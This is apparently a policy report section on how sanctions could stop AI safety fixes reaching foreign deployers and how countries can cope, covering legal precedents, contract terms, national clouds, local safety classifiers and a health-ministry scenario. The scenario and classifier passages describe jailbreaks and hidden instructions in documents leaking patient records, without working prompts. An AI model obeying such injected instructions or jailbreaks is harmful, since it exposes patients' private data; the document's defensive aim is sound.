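The United States has allowed some communications software into Iran for years despite its broad sanctions. In September 2022, two days after the Iranian government cut off internet access for most of the population, the U.S. Treasury (2022) issued General License D-2. A general licence lets anyone who meets its terms provide the software and services it covers without applying for permission. D-2 added social media, video conferencing and the cloud services that support them to what was already allowed. It also added tools such as online maps and automated translation if they include ways to communicate.

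In May 2024 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, wrote these permissions into its permanent regulations. OFAC says the aim is to help ordinary Iranians resist censorship and surveillance by their government. The licence also distinguishes the people from the state. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2022) notes that free services to the Iranian government remained limited to those for personal communications.

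The licence is good evidence that a government can write a workable exemption into strict sanctions. It is weaker evidence that governments will exempt safety fixes for neutral reasons, because it served an American aim. An AI exemption might instead help a hostile ministry run more smoothly. The licence also allows suppliers to provide updates but doesn't require them to, so Iranians can still get their updates late.

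Sanctions on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine treat updates in three different ways:

- **United States.** The exception for bug fixes survives only for certain civil users. ArentFox Schiff lists wholly owned subsidiaries of American companies and some joint ventures among them. A Russian-owned hospital would not qualify.
- **Britain.** The part of its Russia regulations titled *Exceptions and licences* lifts several trade bans for "software updates for civilian use". An update fails the test if it is for the Russian military, another military user or any military purpose.
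- **European Union.** A company can supply software updates that the sanctions would otherwise ban, but only with prior authorisation, according to Squire Patton Boggs.

The British rule is the nearest existing model for a civilian exemption, but its only test is whether there is a military connection. A police surveillance system can be civilian, so an update that made it better at recognising dissidents would pass. Under the Iranian licence, it at least matters whether the customer is the state.

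### ICANN's refusal to disconnect Russia

ICANN, a non-profit based in California, coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. On 28 February 2022 Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked it to impose "strict sanctions" on Russia (Fedorov (2022)). He wanted ICANN to revoke Russia's national domains, including .ru, arrange the withdrawal of security certificates for websites using those domains, and shut down the central address servers located in Russia.

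Two days later, ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request. He wrote that ICANN works to keep the internet from being politicised and has "no sanction-levying authority" (Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*). He warned that acting alone against the Russian domains would have "devastating and permanent effects" (Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*).

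The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, defended ICANN's refusal to take sides, arguing that doing so would have helped China and Russia make the case against an open internet. By the same reasoning, every AI safety fix withheld for political reasons would give other countries a reason to distrust foreign models. But neutrality also had drawbacks, which people under attack were expected to accept. Oksana Prykhodko, a Ukrainian participant in an ICANN (2022) mailing list, wrote from Kyiv during the bombing that Ukraine's digital infrastructure had received no real support from the organisation.

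ICANN was in an easier position than an AI company would be. Domain Incite thought Ukraine had arguably misunderstood ICANN's powers, so ICANN was partly refusing to do something it could not do. Global policies, agreed in advance, also limit what ICANN may do to a country's domain. No such policy has been agreed for AI suppliers, and a supplier that hosts a model can withhold a fix.

### The UN norms

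UN member states have endorsed 11 norms for how governments should use information technology. Three of them relate to safety updates. In 2021, the United Nations published guidance on them from a group of experts that included Americans, Chinese and Russians.

Under one norm, states should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain, so that users can trust the security of products, and should prevent "harmful hidden functions". Under another, they should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about available remedies. Under a third, they should not harm one another's computer emergency response teams, which deal with cyber incidents. The experts added that governments should avoid politicising these teams.

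None of this creates a duty to keep supplying updates. A state could share information about a remedy by telling another country that a repair exists, yet forbid the supplier to deliver it. The supply chain norm is mainly about tampering, and withholding an update doesn't add a hidden function to the product. The norms also don't settle whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that the norms are voluntary and non-binding.

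The same UN guidance repeats the rule of international law that states must not intervene in one another's internal affairs. Withholding a fix to change a country's policy probably does not break this rule, though it may look like intervention. In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo and other economic measures against Nicaragua did not break it, and merely declining to send a classifier seems easier to defend.

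New UN rules seem unlikely to close the gap soon. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* describes a group that had a mandate to develop the norms further from 2021 to 2025. The group worked by consensus, so the United States or China could have blocked any duty to supply updates, which would have fallen mostly on their companies.

### Four possible rules

| Rule | What gets through | Nearest existing example | Main weakness |
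|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt all fixes | Warnings, classifiers and repaired weights for everyone | The ordinary American exception for bug fixes | Hostile armies benefit, and suppliers can label upgrades as fixes |
| Exempt civilian uses | The same, except to military users | Britain's sanctions on Russia | A customer can pass the repaired model to its army or police |
| Exempt flaw warnings only | Descriptions of flaws, without repairs | American rules on Huawei since August 2020 | Many deployers cannot build their own repair |
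| No exemption | Whatever officials approve case by case | The EU's sanctions on Russia | Approval may take longer than attackers need |

The second and third premises do not fully support exempting every fix, but having no exemption ignores the first. A partial exemption would fit the argument better. Warnings and classifiers could go to civilian deployers without a licence, while new weights and any update for an army would need individual approval.

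Warnings about safety flaws are worth exempting from political conditions even when the repair has to wait. A visa office that learns its model is leaking passport data can disconnect the model from its records the same day. The warning should describe the kind of attack without including a working prompt, as Microsoft now does when it gives some security companies written descriptions of flaws instead of code that exploits them.

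If governments could no longer withhold fixes from a hosted model, some would cut off the whole service instead. That would be worse for the deployer but safer for the public, since nobody can jailbreak a model that is switched off. An exemption could therefore protect the public without making sanctions milder.

### Who would decide, and how anyone would detect abuse

The supplier state would normally decide what counts as a safety fix, through the same offices that run its export controls and sanctions, so in a dispute it would be judging its own conduct. A general licence can limit this problem, because the company delivers the update unless the government orders it not to, and an order leaves evidence. If every update needs prior approval, officials can withhold one by not answering the application.

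A general licence leaves the company to judge whether each customer qualifies. For Iran, OFAC issued guidance on the checks it expects from cloud and software providers, and it invites applications for activities the licence doesn't cover (Willkie, 2022). An AI company unsure about a customer might still withhold a safety update to avoid a penalty, so the rule would need to protect companies that made reasonable checks.

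An independent body could help, even without the power to overrule anyone, by testing a model before and after an update and certifying that its scores on agreed capability tests had not risen by more than a small margin. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI already test models together, though a sanctioned country would be unlikely to regard them as neutral. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could hide a back door in a jointly built verification tool, and suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

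Suppliers could make withheld fixes easier to detect by publishing the date and a digital fingerprint of each new classifier. A customer holding the file could then check whether it was current. Customers of hosted models can't see the file, so the independent body would have to try the same unpublished jailbreaks through accounts in several countries and compare the results.

Detecting military use of a civilian fix would be harder. A supplier can monitor for it on its own servers but not on an isolated network. Enforcing a civilian exemption there would require inspectors, and a government that bought an isolated system to keep foreigners out would be reluctant to admit inspectors.

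## How a deploying country can reduce its exposure

Governments have not agreed to exempt AI safety updates from restrictions, so a country that relies on foreign models has to prepare to go without those updates. It can negotiate better terms, keep copies of the models, run them on a national cloud, fix them itself or switch to other models. Most of these measures protect against losing the whole service, and several do little if the model keeps running but no longer receives fixes.

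### Contract terms

A useful contract would require the supplier to send the customer each safety fix as soon as comparable customers get it, and to say which version of the classifier is running. It would also require several months' notice before fixes stop, and compensation if they stop early. The version number matters most to users of a hosted model, who otherwise have trouble noticing a missing fix. These terms add little expense beyond legal fees and perhaps a higher price, but a small country may not have the bargaining power to get them.

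Contractual guarantees of updates protect against the supplier's own decisions, such as neglecting a small market, but not against a government order. The supplier may face prosecution if it defies the order, but owes at most compensation if it obeys, and many contracts excuse even that when the law forbids delivery. The German government's *Requirements for Cloud Platforms in the Federal Administration* tries to address this by requiring the vendor to keep a federal cloud running and in line with versions elsewhere if export rules affect it. An American vendor could sign that clause but could not lawfully honour it if the US government refused an export licence.

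In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest in court any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), a progress report by two Microsoft executives, states that the promise is now legally binding in the company's contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. Such a commitment has some value because a supplier might otherwise choose not to sue, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it negotiated instead. But the promise doesn't guarantee that Microsoft would win, or that it would keep supplying customers during the case. It may not cover a withheld safety fix, because the cloud would keep running under an order to hold back a classifier. Microsoft offered compensation only for disclosing customers' data in violation of EU law.

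Governments can seek assurances from each other. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest agreements like those for security of supply in energy and defence, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies, and exceptions for allies. Unlike a contract with a company, such an agreement would bind the government that might order updates withheld, though a government determined to break it would mostly risk its reputation.

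### Stored code and weights

Microsoft also said in 2025 that it would keep back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland. If a court forced Microsoft to suspend services, European partners would have the legal right to use the code to keep those services running. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel describe partnerships with European cloud companies but do not mention the repository, so it is unclear whether it exists yet.

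A stored copy helps a customer that has lost access, but its value to a customer that no longer receives fixes depends on who can work on it. Engineers with the source code of an ordinary program can find and correct the faulty lines and rebuild the program, though they may need months to understand software that thousands of other people wrote.

Weights are harder to repair than code, because somebody has to retrain the model. Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, made this point to a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). Microsoft's promise covers code and does not mention weights or the data needed for retraining. A ministry that had stored only the weights would have an exact copy of the model, including its vulnerability to every known jailbreak.

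Old copies are still worth keeping because they let a deployer undo an update that makes the model worse. Storage costs almost nothing. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. But most suppliers of closed models never give hosted customers the weights.

### National clouds

S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google, runs Google's cloud software in France. Strubel told the inquiry that Google cannot switch off such a service because the French company runs it day to day without Google's involvement. S3NS staff can also read each update's source code and test the update before installing it. He said they check Google's updates much more carefully than French ministries check Microsoft's, most of which install automatically.

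This protects customers against a sudden cut-off and, to some extent, against a harmful update, but not against missing updates. Strubel said security would decline quickly in any cloud that went without updates for long, including those sold as fully European, since they all contain some foreign software. If all of Europe lost its updates, he said, the situation would soon be untenable.

Providers mostly talk about how long their clouds would keep running, not how long they would stay secure. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its European Sovereign Cloud can "continue operations indefinitely" if it is cut off from the rest of the world. InfoQ (2026) quotes a sceptic who asked whether it relies on licences or updates that someone outside the EU could revoke. Microsoft's Azure Local runs on customers' own machines. Earlier versions had to contact Microsoft every 90 days to keep their support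 and functions, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). A fully disconnected version is now available, but customers need specific permission to use it, and a government could force Microsoft to end their subscriptions.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published a set of criteria called C3A in April 2026 to help customers judge how independent a cloud is. One criterion requires the service to continue after the provider cuts its network links outside the EU, and the provider has to test this every year, as arc42's *C3A* explains. Souveraine.tech's *C3A, ou la défiance méthodique* lists more of the criteria:

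- The cloud can run disconnected for 90 days.
- The provider backs up the source code every 24 hours and keeps at least five versions.
- Local engineers can build and deliver an emergency patch without outside help.

Without those engineers, a disconnected cloud would keep running but gradually become less secure. Strubel said some 50,000 software flaws become public each year, or about 12,000 every 90 days. Most would not affect any given cloud, but the local engineers would have to work out which did. Even the BSI's vice president, Thomas Caspers, said that nobody would be able to run such clouds "completely decoupled for years to come", according to heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*.

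National clouds are also expensive to staff. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* reports that S3NS has nearly 200 employees, who run what Beckett (2026) describes as a single region with three zones. Beckett points out that Google's software is too large for any one person to understand, and that Google's own operators work near its developers, while a partner's staff do not. Such a team could probably keep the cloud running for weeks or months, but it could not take over all of Google's repair work.

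The German requirements reflect this limit. A federal cloud must be able to run without any connection to the vendor, but the vendor must do all the bug fixing. According to heise online's *Despite dependency and data protection risks*, Delos, an SAP subsidiary that runs Microsoft's cloud services for the German public sector, is partly meant to buy the government time in a dispute, and that aim is realistic. Delos has since signed an agreement with Microsoft to keep services going if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe, and another with its French counterpart, Bleu, to help each other in a crisis (Delos Cloud, 2025).

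### Making fixes at home

A ministry cannot retrain a hosted foreign model, because it does not have the weights, but it can put its own safety classifier in front of the model. The ministry's software sends each request to the classifier, forwards it to the supplier only if it passes, and checks the answer on the way back. The supplier does not have to cooperate. Building the classifier takes seven steps:

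1. Collect attacks from public reports, the ministry's own logs, friendly governments and paid testers.
2. Write down what the classifier should block, along with similar requests it should allow. Doctors, for instance, have good reasons to ask about overdoses.
3. Use another model to write thousands of variations of both kinds of request, and have experts check a sample.
4. Train a small open-weight model on most of these examples.
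5. Test it on the remaining examples and on ordinary traffic, then choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it.
6. Run it for several days without letting it block anything, to see which harmless requests it would have stopped.
7. Switch it on, keep the previous version in case of trouble, and start again when someone finds a new jailbreak.

The fifth step is difficult because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are attacks, and the classifier blocks 90 percent of them but also blocks 1 percent of harmless requests. It will block 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so about 99 percent of its alarms will be false. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent of harmless requests would still leave about 1,000 false alarms. The ministry could reduce them further by passing suspicious requests to a slower but more accurate model.

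A local classifier can catch only what appears in the text, because it cannot monitor the foreign model's internal activity as some suppliers' classifiers do. The ministry will also learn about new attacks later than the supplier would, because it sees only its own users.

A deploying country needs a test team to check that its local classifier works and that the supplier's fixes are still arriving. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that testing models and training people to run them would cost a country tens of millions of dollars a year. That expense only makes sense if many ministries share the team. The team can lose access to the models it tests, as Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly did in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. A national team should therefore keep its test attacks and past results on its own computers,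 and also practise on open-weight models.

A country's computer emergency response team could accept reports of jailbreaks and promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith. This would take only a few trained staff and a secure way to send reports. But researchers may prefer to tell the supplier, which can pay them and repair the model for everyone. Microsoft gives governments in 27 European countries free warnings about cyber threats. These are useful, but a dispute that stops the updates might stop the warnings too.

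A country can hire staff to retrain a model, but they are useful only if the country holds the model's weights and may legally alter them. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of adapting an open-weight model to a national language or field at a few million dollars. Training a model to refuse a new kind of request uses similar methods, so it probably costs about the same or less. Nobody seems to have published the cost of maintaining a national safety classifier. Most of it would presumably be salaries, and ten engineers at $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year.

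The staff have to be permanent, because attackers will keep finding new jailbreaks. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, make a similar point about India, which has invested in computers and its own models but lacks a coordinated system for updating models and monitoring them after release. Their formula for a country's control over its models adds the effect of spending on models to this term:

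θ × D × C

In the term θDC, D is the country's capacity in data and C its capacity in computing, each between 0 and 1, and θ is how strongly the two reinforce each other. A country with 0.8 in computing and 0.1 in data gets 0.08θ, while one with 0.45 in each has the same total but gets about 0.20θ. The formula is an assumption, but it suits this problem well because even a supercomputer cannot train a good classifier without records of attacks.

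### Second suppliers and fallback models

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, keep an open-weight model as a fallback, and regularly practise switching to it. This is the only measure that addresses both the loss of fixes and the loss of the whole service, but it means paying to connect and test several models when a ministry normally needs one.

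Using two American suppliers would protect a ministry from a US order that stopped one company's safety updates, but not from an order that stopped all American companies from updating systems in the ministry's country. Adding a Chinese supplier would solve that problem, but many governments would not trust a Chinese company with health or tax records.

Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for what a country without a frontier developer can realistically build:

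| What the country builds | Rough cost | How it helps when fixes stop |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Ministries have somewhere to move |
| Legal control over data, and the power to audit AI systems | Modest | Auditors may discover that a fix is missing, but cannot supply it |
| Open-weight models adapted to national needs | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | Local staff already know how to retrain the fallback |
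| Model testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Someone can find flaws and check local repairs |

Access to the fallback also depends on politics. In July 2026, when the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, 179 company founders and member companies of a trade association wrote to the government to defend access to them. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The US government decided against a ban that summer, but Woodward and Rogoyski warn that one government could still control both a country's main supplier and its fallback. They advise countries to store the weights they have lawfully obtained and to own enough computers to run them, since a government can close a download site or hosting service as easily as a supplier's own service.

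Computers are the main expense in running a stored model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. The country would also need people who could repair the model if its developer stopped publishing new versions.

Small countries can share the cost of computing facilities. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips. In 2026, the United Arab Emirates paid for a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. Partners would have to agree in advance whose ministries get computing time in a crisis, because several might need it at once.

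Shared or not, these centres rely on foreign suppliers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the CNAS index of national AI projects, about 70 percent of the projects involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. CNAS concluded that countries which build data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly end up depending on a different part of the American industry. A country with its own centre still needs chip drivers and firmware from abroad, but it is somewhat less exposed to withheld safety updates because it can update its classifier itself.

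### What governments have adopted

France has gone furthest in making independence compulsory. When operators of vital services put critical systems in a cloud, they must use a provider that has passed SecNumCloud, a French certification with about 1,200 checks, including some on who owns and runs the provider. S3NS is one provider that has passed. Germany's C3A framework is voluntary, though federal agencies can require it when they buy cloud services. CISPE, an association of European cloud companies, says that C3A does not protect customers from American law and entrenches their dependence on the largest providers, according to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*.

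The European Commission has a framework for scoring cloud services on several aspects of sovereignty. Strubel considers scores useful for measuring dependence but has warned that a service can score well while remaining fully exposed to foreign law. The Commission planned to propose a Cloud and AI Development Act on 27 May 2026. The act could turn such criteria into law once the member states and the European Parliament agree on a text. The EU also aims to raise €200 billion for AI, including the gigafactories, through its InvestAI programme.

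Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. A group of British companies is also training an open-weight national model, due in late 2026, on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI uses about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models uses 25 to 35 times as much. Britain is therefore preparing to run, test and adapt models, but not to replace the American ones.

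The United States is taking similar precautions. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems.

These measures mostly concern where a system runs, who operates it and who owns the computers. None appears to require a government to maintain a safety classifier for the foreign models its ministries use, although that would be one of the cheaper precautions.

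### A health ministry without fixes for six months

Suppose a health ministry uses a hosted American model in two tools. A public chatbot answers patients' questions and can look up their appointments and test results, and a second tool summarises medical records for clinic staff. The supplier state then announces that the ministry will get no new safety fixes until its country drops a tax on digital services. The model keeps running, and attackers find two serious jailbreaks a month, as in the earlier example.

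Under a weak plan, the health ministry has a contract with notice and compensation clauses and keeps its patient records in a national data centre. Under a strong plan, it also has its own classifier and a share in a national test team, and it has practised using an open-weight model kept on government computers.

On day one, the ministry with the weak plan has its lawyers write to the supplier, which replies that it must obey the order. The minister correctly says that the service is as safe as it was yesterday. The ministry with the strong plan immediately stops the chatbot from opening patients' records, so people have to log in to an ordinary website for their test results. It also stops the staff tool from reading documents from outside the health service, because they could contain hidden instructions. The test team runs its full set of attacks and saves the results for comparison.

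By the end of the first month, two new jailbreaks are circulating. The ministry with the weak plan learns of one from a newspaper. An official tries it on the chatbot and gets a stranger's medical test results. The ministry shuts the chatbot down but leaves the staff tool running because clinics rely on it. Nobody knows whether the same jailbreak works on that tool. Under the strong plan, the test team finds that one of the two jailbreaks works, and engineers retrain the classifier within a week or so. Clinic staff complain that the retrained classifier blocks some reasonable questions about drug doses. Meanwhile, doctors compare the open-weight model's summaries with the American model's on a sample of records.

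By month six, attackers have found 12 jailbreaks. All of them may still work against the ministry with the weak plan, which is still running a public tender for a new model. That ministry can switch off the staff tool, accept the risk or ask the government to give up the tax. If the local classifier stops three quarters of the jailbreaks, three remain a threat to the ministry with the strong plan, and none of them can reach patients' records through the chatbot. This ministry has moved its staff tool to the open-weight model, which writes slightly worse summaries, but its own engineers can repair the model. It would still like the American fixes back, but doesn't need them enough to ask the government to change its tax policy.

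If the supplier state had kept the stoppage secret, neither ministry would have known to start responding on day one. Under the weak plan, the stoppage might have gone unnoticed for the full six months. Under the strong plan, the test team would have had a good chance of discovering it by comparing results with a neighbouring country.

A poor country that can't afford the computers or the test team could still take the strong plan's first steps, disconnecting the chatbot from patients' records and keeping outside documents away from the staff tool. These steps cost almost nothing and prevent the worst leak in the example. Similarly, Woodward and Rogoyski say that a country's spending on basic security almost certainly buys more protection today than its spending on training models.
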